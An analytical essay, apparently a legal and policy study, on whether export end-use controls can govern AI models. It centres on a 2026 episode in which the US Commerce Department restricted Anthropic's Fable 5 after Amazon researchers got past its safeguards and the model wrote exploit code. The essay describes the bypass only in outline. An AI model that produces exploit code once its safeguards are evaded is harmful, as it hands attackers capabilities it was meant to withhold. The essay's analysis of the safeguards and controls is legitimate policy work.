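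The military rule is narrower. For exports to China, it covers only the items that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists in a supplement to Part 744, so it is an end-use control but not a catch-all. A separate rule on military intelligence covers any item going to the intelligence arms of the armed forces in China, Russia and several other countries. BIS reviews license applications under this rule with a presumption of denial, which means it starts by assuming it will refuse.

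Part 744 also restricts services. Americans need a licence for work they know may help a foreign biological weapons programme, even if no goods or software leave the country.

None of these rules deals with ordinary crime. If a foreign ransomware gang used the tutor to break into a hospital, that would be neither a weapons use nor a military one, so exporters would be barred from supplying the gang only if the government had already put it on a restricted list. The rules therefore fit the tutor's dangerous biology skills much better than its hacking skills, even though the evidence for the hacking skills is stronger. They also don't cover sales to Americans in the United States, because those aren't exports.

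### What counts as knowing

An exporter can "know" something under these rules without being certain of it, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's definition of knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur. Officials can infer this awareness if the exporter consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided finding out. According to a post on NYU's compliance and enforcement blog, the standard targets "willful blindness" and has been in the regulations since 1996.

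BIS guidance for exporters describes warning signs, or red flags, such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers. An exporter who sees one must look into it. Otherwise, the exporter can generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to investigate further.

In 2004, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a stricter standard that would have replaced "high probability" with "more likely than not" and judged exporters by what a reasonable person would have realised. It would also have dropped the requirement that an exporter actually knew the facts it disregarded. The current definition contains none of these changes. They would probably have made it easier to hold careless companies responsible, and careless companies are a more likely problem with consumer AI than companies that knowingly supply weapons programmes.

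### Is-informed letters

BIS can also impose a licence requirement by sending a company an is-informed letter. The letter specifies exports that now need a licence because there is an unacceptable risk that someone will use them for, or divert them to, one of the uses in Part 744. From then on, the company needs a licence for those exports whatever it believes about its customers. A company that has received no letter may still need a licence under the ordinary rules.

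Nvidia received such a letter in August 2022. The company told investors that it now needed a licence to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia, and that the government had cited the risk of military use. The A100 had been on sale for about two years. The requirement took effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS published general rules on advanced chips that October. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the same instrument on Anthropic over Claude Fable 5.

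A letter from BIS is fast and can be precise, and it makes the government responsible for recognising the danger, using intelligence that a private exporter lacks. That makes it attractive for AI, where a new jailbreak can change the risk overnight. But it binds only the company that receives it. If a rival sells a tutor with the same hidden ability, BIS has to find out about it and write to the rival as well. Companies also get no general standard in advance to design their products to.

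### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, is a catch-all for unlisted dual-use items. It covers three kinds of use:

- work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or on missiles that could deliver them
- military uses in a country under an arms embargo, such as building the item into a weapon
- parts for military goods that someone exported from the EU illegally

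If the national authority informs an exporter that its items are or may be for one of these uses, the exporter needs a licence. If the exporter becomes aware of such a use itself, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. In the United States, by contrast, an exporter's own knowledge triggers the licence requirement directly.

A member state can also require a licence when the exporter merely has grounds for suspecting such a use. The same sale could therefore need a licence in one member state but not in another, which is awkward for software that a company can sell from any of them.

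Article 5 covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items that are or may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. Cyber-surveillance items are those specially designed to covertly monitor people through their data or communications. The triggers are the same as in Article 4, except that Article 5 refers to what the exporter learns from its own due diligence. In its 2024 guidelines, the European Commission explained that awareness means positive knowledge and that a mere possibility of misuse is not enough. It added that exporters must take steps to inform themselves.

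A police force could use a general AI model to sift through dissidents' messages, but Article 5 would probably not cover the model because its maker did not specially design it for covert surveillance, and the homework tutor is even less likely to be covered.

The United Kingdom has kept a weapons catch-all based on earlier EU law and made suspicion a trigger for all of it. An exporter with grounds for suspecting a weapons use needs a licence unless it has made all reasonable enquiries and satisfied itself that the suspicion is wrong. This gives exporters a reason to investigate. Britain also widened its military end-use control in 2022, but exempted food, clothing and other consumer goods to limit the effect on ordinary trade. As with the mass-market rule for encryption, lawmakers assumed that goods sold to the general public are less of a concern.

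| Control | Items covered | Use or user that triggers it | Who must know what | Duty that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons rules | Any item under the regulations | Nuclear, chemical or biological weapons; missiles | The exporter knows of the use, or BIS has informed it of the risk | Get a licence |
| US military rule, for China | Items in a supplement to Part 744 | Military uses and users | The same | Get a licence |
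| US military-intelligence rule | Any item under the regulations | Military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries | The same | Get a licence, which officials presume they will refuse |
| EU Article 4 | Unlisted dual-use items | The same kinds of weapons; military uses in embargoed countries; parts for illegally exported military goods | The authority has informed the exporter, or the exporter is aware | If informed, get a licence; if aware, notify the authority, which decides |
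| EU Article 5 | Unlisted cyber-surveillance items | Repression; serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law | The same, including what due diligence reveals | The same |
| UK weapons control | Unlisted dual-use items | Nuclear, chemical or biological weapons; missiles | The authority has informed the exporter, or the exporter is aware or has grounds for suspicion | If informed, get a licence; if aware, notify the authority; if only suspicious, make enquiries that settle the matter or get a licence |

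The American standard is somewhere between the two European ones. In the United States, an exporter who thinks a weapons use is highly probable, but is not sure of it, already "knows" about that use. In an EU country without the suspicion option, the same exporter could argue that it was not yet aware.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The newest American end-use control, which took effect on 19 November 2026, concerns the computing power used to build and run AI models. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains that the control was meant to stop Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy advanced Nvidia chips from renting time on them in data centres outside China. Companies such as Megaspeed International had spent billions of dollars on chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology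 firms.

Earlier BIS decisions had left this gap open. The law firm Wiley Rein writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the export regulations.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out a new control on advanced AI chips. A supplier needs a licence to send these chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will give access to a significant amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Officials decide each application on its merits.

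Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres networked to work as one count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between two buildings.

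Suppose a supplier sells 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Norway that serves only Norwegian banks. The supplier needs no licence under this control. A year later, the data centre's operator agrees to rent 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese AI company. The operator must now get a licence, even though the chips haven't moved and it played no part in the original export. An operator that was already serving such a customer before the rule has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or, in BIS's words, "face future export restrictions".

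Suppliers and data centres also have to investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them indirectly. These checks go much further than the general guidance on red flags.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS's reason is that these functions "do not pose the same national security threat". A Chinese video platform can therefore rent 1,000 H100s in Norway to rank its videos without anyone needing a licence, but the data centre would need one if the platform used them to train a chatbot.

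This exemption covers a benign use, but the chips that rank videos can also train a model that writes exploits. To rely on it, someone has to know what the chips are doing and keep checking, because a customer can change the program in minutes. The rule already requires a licence if the use later changes, but a data centre operator that doesn't look at its customers' work could easily miss the change.

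An AI tutoring company might reasonably ask for a similar exemption for education, but its case would be weaker. A recommender system normally gives its users a list of videos and never lets them use the chips for anything else, whereas a pupil who gets past the tutor's safeguards can use the underlying model directly. The exemption for recommender systems also covers few customers, each renting hundreds of chips under contract, so an operator can realistically ask each one what it is doing.

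The attacks that matter most for latent capabilities use too little compute to reach the threshold. Some need only one high-end chip for less than a day, and a customer renting one H100 uses less than a seven-hundredth of the threshold. The rule is meant to stop companies from training and running advanced models at scale, and it barely affects people who retrain someone else's model.

The rule also formally removed the 2025 control-list entry for AI model weights, which the government had never enforced. The government therefore relies more on end-use controls and letters to restrict exports of advanced models' weights.

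The rule may still change, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Its origin was also unusual. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that BIS described the rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to TechSpot, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this as a sign that the Commerce Department, which is responsible for enforcing the rule, had resisted it.

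### The homework tutor under these rules

In form A, the developer runs the tutor on its own servers in the United States, and a pupil in Brazil uses it through a website. The first difficulty is that this may not count as an export. According to Wiley Rein, BIS has long held that a company doesn't export software by letting people abroad use it on an American server, as long as they can't download it and don't receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. The firm thinks the November rule narrows this position without overturning it. EU law leaves more room to argue that such access is an export, because its definition includes making software available electronically to someone outside the EU.

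The American restriction on services could still apply to form A. If the developer knew that a pupil's account belonged to a foreign biological weapons programme, it could not safely keep serving that account, even though no software had crossed a border.

But the developer almost certainly wouldn't know. Suppose the tutor has 3 million users abroad, each with an email address and a password. The developer has no delivery address or purchase order to check, and no business whose needs it could compare with the product. A hardware seller could notice that a small bakery had ordered a supercomputer, but a weapons scientist who signs up for help with biology homework looks like any other user to the developer.

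The developer does know that misuse is possible, and it may have measured the danger in its own tests. Suppose each user has a one-in-a-million chance of using the tutor for weapons work. The chance that at least one of the 3 million does so is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000 ≈ 95%.

The developer is then aware of a high probability that somebody will misuse the product, but the probability that any given user will do so is only 0.0001%.

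The legal result depends on which probability counts. Under the nuclear rule, the test is what the exporter knows about the item at the time of export, which favours looking at each transaction separately. On that reading, the developer knows nothing that would require a licence. If the 95% counted, every company with enough customers would need a licence for every sale, including companies that sell search engines or chemistry textbooks. Regulators have good reason not to count it, but then general knowledge of a danger, however well founded, doesn't trigger the control.

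In form B, the small education firm stands between the developer and the pupils. The developer can easily check the firm because it is a registered company with a website and a bank account. But the check would only confirm that the firm sells homework help. It would not show what a particular pupil is doing. The firm may know the names of schools and parents but not realize that the model can write an exploit.

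The US weapons rules cover indirect uses, so the firm in the middle doesn't excuse a developer that knows what is happening. But the developer is unlikely to know unless the law makes the two companies share information. The November rule partly addresses this for computing power, because it covers indirect access and requires suppliers to investigate beyond the company that signs the contract.

In form C, the maker posts the weights for anyone to download. BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as a form of export, although it is a separate question whether the regulations apply to published software at all. Even if they did, the maker would have to know about a dangerous use when it posted the weights, before anyone had downloaded them, for the controls to apply. It will never deal with most of the people who later get the file from a friend or another website.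 A letter from BIS could stop the maker from posting a new version, but the old one would already be in circulation.

End-use controls work much better when weights go to a named customer. If a foreign laboratory whose staff worked for a military intelligence agency offered to buy a private copy of the tutor's model, the seller could find out about the connection and apply for a licence. These rules were designed for this kind of sale, with one buyer, one contract and one decision.

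### Making a company know

A company that hosts its product can learn a great deal about its users by checking their identities and monitoring what they ask. Suppose the tutor's monitoring flags a user who has spent a week asking how to stabilise a dangerous virus in an aerosol, and whose payment card belongs to a foreign military institute. Once staff have seen this, the developer has knowledge of one user and one probable use. It would have to stop serving that user or seek a licence, and in practice it would close the account.

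The United States already makes similar checks a condition of selling some chips to China. In January 2026 it began considering some exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips case by case. The law firm Pillsbury lists among the requirements that the buyer have know-your-customer procedures, meant to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule requires the exporter to certify that the recipient has shown its security procedures to be sufficient. A regulator could require comparable procedures from a company that hosts a highly capable model.

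A knowledge standard gives companies a reason not to monitor how their products are used, unless the law also requires them to. A developer that reads its logs may find something it has to act on, but if it keeps no logs, it can say it didn't know. The American rule on wilful avoidance limits this incentive, because a developer that switched off its monitoring after three alarming reports would be in serious legal trouble. But a developer that never had any monitoring could argue that it had never seen a red flag. The careful company would then face more legal risk than the careless one, which is a strong argument for making some monitoring compulsory.

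Automated monitoring also makes it unclear when a company knows something. A classifier might flag a conversation a month before any employee reads the alert. Export Law Blog, discussing a case against the company Amplifier Research, points out that the definition of knowledge does not settle when a company, as distinct from its employees, knows a fact. GW Thompson Law asks a similar question about a case in which the exporter may never have read an outside tip-off. AI companies receive far more warnings than ordinary exporters do, and many of the warnings are false, so a regulator would need to say which alerts a person must review and how quickly.

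Identity checks also have drawbacks, and cloud companies have opposed them before. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identities of their foreign customers. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, responded with "grave concerns" about the effect on businesses and on users who value their privacy. The group had a financial interest in objecting because its members would have had to pay for the checks, but the privacy objection is particularly strong for a homework tutor. Its users are mostly children, and the developer would be collecting identity documents from millions of them to find a handful of adults. Those adults could evade the checks by using a stolen identity or borrowing a child's account.

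A threshold could reduce this burden, as it does in the November rule. The developer could let pupils use the tutor with an ordinary account and require identification only from customers who want to fine-tune the model, send very large numbers of automated requests, or unlock restricted biology and security functions. Identification would still miss a patient attacker who asks a few questions a day from an ordinary account, so the developer would have to detect that person from the content of their questions.

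Identity checks would achieve little for form C, because the first person to pass one could post the file elsewhere.

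## What happened when the United States put a consumer AI model under export control?

On 12 June 2026, three days after the public release of Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to the model. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the model off for everyone for nearly three weeks. The department gave no reason in its letter, and several lawyers doubt that answering a foreigner's question is an export.

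### The order, the shutdown and the return

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary review of new AI models. A developer could ask whether its model was a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency would decide, using a classified threshold for hacking ability. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners.

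Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised mandatory licensing of new models, but he left agencies' existing legal powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its sister product Mythos 5 on 9 June, before the review existed, but it had let American and British government testers attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes the model as reviewed and cleared. However, the government did not yet have a procedure for clearing models.

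Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around the safeguards. By Anthropic's account, their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on a copy of the letter, reports that Anthropic needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide" or to release it to any "foreign person", and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. A foreign person means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as any company incorporated abroad. Anthropic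 therefore needed a licence to release the models to a pupil in Brazil, a Brazilian exchange student in Ohio or some of its engineers.

The requirement took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality. It announced the worldwide shutdown the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. A small firm that had built a homework tutor on Fable 5 would have lost its model on a Friday evening, even if all its pupils were American.

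Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that he was satisfied with the safeguards. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place until 30 June, when the department lifted them for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier to block Amazon's technique. Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

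Anthropic also published four commitments. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it would give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, and its staff would help the testers. It would tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. It would supply computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and it would work with other companies towards a shared voluntary standard. Some of this continued earlier work with the government. Much of the rest resembles the review that Trump had made voluntary four weeks earlier, but Anthropic drew up its list while its best product was under a compulsory control.

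### How dangerous was the bypass?

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. An unnamed official similarly told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

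Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, answered questions about the letter at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, and that another Commerce Department body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was responsible for such assessments. S&P Global's account of the hearing includes no findings from CAISI. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Both accounts could be right, since strong safeguards can still have a weakness, but CAISI's own explanation would be better evidence than a summary from Kessler or Anthropic.

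Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. On 12 June it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws were few, minor and already known. By 30 June it had tested other models on the same material, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws. Every model it tried could also write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models.

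This is good evidence that Amazon's examples were easy, but weaker evidence about the technique, because a method that works on an easy flaw might also work on a hard one. With its safeguards off, the model behind Fable 5 had exploited known Firefox crashes ten times as often as Opus 4.8, so a better test would have applied Amazon's method to a target that only the stronger model could exploit. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it does not describe such a test.

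Anthropic's "minor" label is also questionable. In its first statement, the company mentioned only the discovery of flaws, and it mentioned the exploit code in the second. Anthropic itself classifies exploit development as a high-risk use that Fable 5 is supposed to block. A demonstration for one simple flaw is much less serious than a cyber weapon, but it isn't clearly just an intrusion into the safety margin either.

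R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes an outside cybersecurity researcher who examined the findings and sided with Anthropic. She concluded that Amazon's team was "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI" and thought the government's response had harmed the country's defences. More than 80 security executives and experts also signed a letter urging Lutnick to lift the controls, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. The letter is evidence of how much defenders valued the models, but its signers had not necessarily seen Amazon's report.

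The public evidence favors Anthropic's account of what Amazon demonstrated. It is still unknown how much further the technique could have gone.

The bypass may not have been the government's only concern. Lutnick's letter also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted customers already had some safeguards lifted, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards can't fully explain the letter. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* mentions reports that US authorities feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5. That fear would much better explain a control aimed at foreign military intelligence, but Lutnick did not cite it.

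His silence also encouraged suspicion about motives. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company objected to the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export control, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. None of this proves retaliation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that the department could have ended the speculation by explaining the threat and what a company must do about it.

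### The two legal grounds

Commentators at first had to guess which legal authority Lutnick had used for the letter, and Just Security expected it to be the rules on weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and it showed that he had relied on two other provisions.

The first was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows is-informed letters about exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking ability gives a finding under this section some factual basis.

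But Lutnick applied the requirement to every country and every foreign person. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using this section to require a licence regardless of country or use. Lutnick's best defence would be that a control limited to Russia would achieve little, because a Russian intelligence officer can easily open an account from Canada. The same officer could also use an American's account, though, which the letter did not restrict.

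Lutnick's second ground was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. This ground fits a worldwide control better because it concerns the technology itself, wherever it goes. HEAL Security describes the letter as the department's first use of the provision against a commercially available AI model.

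On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, questioned the procedure behind the controls in a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick containing twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in section 4817 before identifying the models as an emerging technology. They also asked for the technical evaluations, and whether other public models had the same capability.

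At the July hearing Kessler acknowledged that no interagency review had taken place and said none was required. BIS consults the State, Defense and Energy departments about licence applications, but not necessarily about is-informed letters. Its practice for letters does not obviously resolve a question about section 4817, which the members of Congress understood to have its own process.

Section 744.22(b) expressly allows a private letter to one company, but it deals with military intelligence in named countries. Section 4817 is broad enough, but it may require a process that the department skipped. A court might let the department combine the two, especially since judges often defer to the government on national security, but the department would still have to show that Anthropic was exporting something.

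### Is answering a prompt an export?

Suppose a student in Toronto asks a tutor built on Fable 5 to explain photosynthesis, and the model replies from a server in the United States. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control.

| What counts as the export | Whose access would need a licence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who handle them, or a foreign buyer of a copy | Ordinary users never receive them |
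| Use of the running model | Every foreign user | The department has long treated remote use as outside its rules |
| A particular answer | Foreign users who receive controlled information | The letter covered whole models, not answers |

The weights are the easiest case, because anyone who has them can run the model. But a control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign engineers and would not affect the pupil. The company might need some of those engineers to fix the weakness that worried the government.

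The letter makes sense only if using the model counts as an export. BIS had treated remote use of cloud software as a service, not an export, in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on the BIS website in June and that companies have relied on them widely. BIS can reverse an advisory opinion, but it would normally explain why, and a private letter to one company gave the rest of the industry no explanation.

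To cover foreigners inside the United States, the department relied on the idea of a deemed export. If an American company releases controlled technology or source code to a Canadian student in Ohio, the law treats the release as an export to Canada. So the legal question is whether an answer from Fable 5 "releases" Fable 5.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls that reading a considerable stretch. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. The student in Ohio sees an explanation of photosynthesis, but not the model's weights, architecture or source code.

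The essay strengthens this argument by comparing the model to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people write and can read, but not object code, the converted form that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code. A Fable 5 user has even less to work with than someone who has a program's object code. The comparison helps only with foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad can itself be an export. For the pupil in Toronto, Anthropic would have to rely more on the cloud opinions.

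The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has repeatedly warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models. If a rival can reproduce much of what makes a model valuable from its answers, the government could argue that access amounts to release.

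Harvard Law Review answers that object code does not count as a release either merely because laborious extraction is possible. This is a fair legal point, but it understates the practical difference, because Anthropic says rivals are already extracting abilities through distillation. A bigger weakness is that the distillation argument depends on volume. It might justify a control on an account that sends millions of systematic questions, but not on a pupil who asks ten a night, because the pupil is not copying the model.

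The last theory treats individual answers as controlled technology. Export law defines technology roughly as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. If Fable 5 told a foreign user how to build a listed hacking tool, that explanation might be controlled, and the user would undeniably have received it. This theory fits the actual danger better than the others.

It also supports a much smaller control. An account of photosynthesis is not needed to build anything on a control list, so the company would need a licence only for certain answers, and it could comply by blocking them. Lutnick's letter instead attached the licence requirement to the models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make. The government could argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to catch the dangerous answers, so the government had to stop all answers as a precaution.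 As Rozenshtein recognises, the case for a blanket ban then depends on whether the safeguards worked, which the two sides already disputed.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable, though legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency may already have. The bill was still pending when the controls ended on 30 June, so Lutnick could not have relied on it.

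Treasury sanctions would have avoided some of these problems, because they already cover certain cloud services for Russia. But the law that authorizes them protects "informational materials", which arguably include a language model's output. According to the Harvard Law Review, that route is even weaker legally than the one the department took.

### The lawsuit

Anthropic chose to negotiate, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, filed its complaint in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to strike down the directive and signalled that it would also seek an order to stop enforcement. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes Legion's claim to a contractual right to use Fable 5, which the company called integral to building and running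 its platform. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control statute and that the models' answers were protected informational materials.

The department lifted the controls a week later, and there is no known ruling on whether the directive was legal. American courts generally decline to decide disputes that have ended, unless the same party is likely to face the same action again, so the withdrawal may have ended Legion's chance of a ruling. If so, the department can still use its theory of remote access in a future letter.

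An AI developer has little reason to bring that test case. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's review of the episode, suggests that cooperation may get faster and better results than litigation. That is probably sound advice for a company trying to restore its product. But if every developer follows it, the limits of the power will stay unclear, and the customers who bear much of the harm will have to challenge it themselves.

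### What became of the voluntary review

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, but only to a short list of partners approved by the government, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Mayer Brown reports that OpenAI limited the release at the government's request and called this a short-term step towards wider release. Two weeks earlier, the government had shown what it could do to a company that went ahead with a launch.

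In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next laboratory come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether BIS has used those tools on a later model, since is-informed letters are normally private. The public learned of this one because hundreds of millions of people could have noticed that Fable 5 had vanished, and because Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter. A letter that delayed an unreleased model might go unnoticed.

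The administration developed the review largely in private. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks. On 4 August, officials went through the draft framework with several companies in Washington. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. The administration finalised the framework that month, but it was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

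The document was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to the document, or whether participating companies could still share their models with foreign governments. The last question matters to bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, whose testers made some of the most informative attacks on Fable 5 before its launch.

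The government has a legitimate reason to keep its test questions secret, since developers could train models to do well on them. But publishing the procedure would not help anyone pass a hacking test, and a company needs to know who decides, how long a decision takes and what it can do if it disagrees.

### A catch-all control on a product with millions of users

The letter avoided the knowledge problem that makes catch-all controls weak for consumer AI, because Anthropic did not have to discover that a particular user worked for a foreign intelligence service. Officials could also stop a hosted model within hours, which would have been very valuable if Amazon had found a universal jailbreak.

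Lutnick restricted access to Fable 5 by nationality, which Anthropic didn't record, so Americans lost access too, even though they were always allowed to use it. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality, HSF Kramer reports. This was presumably so that it could cut off only the people covered by such a directive. For a homework tutor, this would mean asking fourteen-year-olds for their citizenship, which has the same drawbacks as other identity checks.

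Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for individually validated licences, a procedure suited to selling a machine to a named factory. Officials could not examine millions of pupils one by one, and BIS normally presumes that it will refuse licences under the military-intelligence rule. The licence requirement was therefore a ban in practice until the two sides negotiated its removal.

The order in which the models returned shows how much easier these controls are to apply to known customers. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 and is much more useful to an attacker, but it came back first because its customers were organisations that Lutnick could list. Fable 5, the public version, stayed off for five more days because nobody could list its users.

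The letter could have restricted only the dangerous function. For example, Lutnick might have told Anthropic to send all security-related requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 until it had fixed the bypass. Fable 5 already handled blocked requests this way in Anthropic's own apps, so benign uses such as tutoring could have continued. However, officials would have been relying on the classifiers they believed Amazon had defeated. That might justify a complete shutdown for the days it takes to check whether a bypass method works on harder targets, but the government would need to check quickly and tell the company what it found.

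The shutdown also caused problems abroad. The European Commission warned that the controls should not be discriminatory. According to MeriTalk's summary of a later Congressional Research Service report, the withdrawal renewed other countries' efforts to depend less on American AI. A school in Canada that had lost its AI tutor without explanation might well prefer a model it could download and keep, even if its safeguards were weaker.

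## Can export controls reach models whose weights are public?

US export rules barely cover models with public weights today, because the rules exclude software and technology that the public can freely obtain. The government could narrow that exclusion or act before a developer posts its model. But the best open-weight models are now Chinese, so an American control could keep a capability from attackers only while American models were ahead, which would be a few months on current figures.

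Form C, the downloadable version of the homework tutor, lacks almost everything an export licence depends on. Its maker has no customer to check and can't recall the copies, and anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards with a little further training.

### The exclusion for published material

Section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*) excludes from the regulations unclassified technology and software that someone has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Ways of doing this include putting it in a public library or posting it on a website open to everyone. An AI tutor whose weights anyone may download and pass on appears to qualify for this exclusion.

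The catch-all controls then don't cover the file either, because they apply only to items within the regulations. The separate restriction on services could still apply to an American engineer who knowingly helped a foreign weapons programme adapt the tutor.

WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), a law firm's alert, notes that whether a model qualifies depends on the terms of its licence. It isn't enough for the maker to call the model open. If the tutor's licence let people download the weights but not share them, that would restrict further dissemination, and the regulations might still apply. A maker that tried to limit the spread of its model could therefore face more regulation than one that gave it away unconditionally.

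The exclusion covers material that someone "has" made available, and the tutor's weights are unpublished until the maker uploads them. Officials would therefore have their best legal argument for a letter before the upload, though the maker could reply that the exclusion permits posting a file online.

The exclusion already has two exceptions. Some published encryption software stays under the regulations unless its source code meets further conditions. So do certain files for making guns, if someone posts them online ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. The Commerce Department could add an exception for dangerous weights, and the gun files are a useful precedent because they are also digital and easy to copy. But officials can identify a gun file by the object it produces. The tutor's weights produce lessons on long division and might produce a working exploit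 after some retraining, so an exception for weights would need a test of what people can make the model do.

### The rule that listed weights but left out open models

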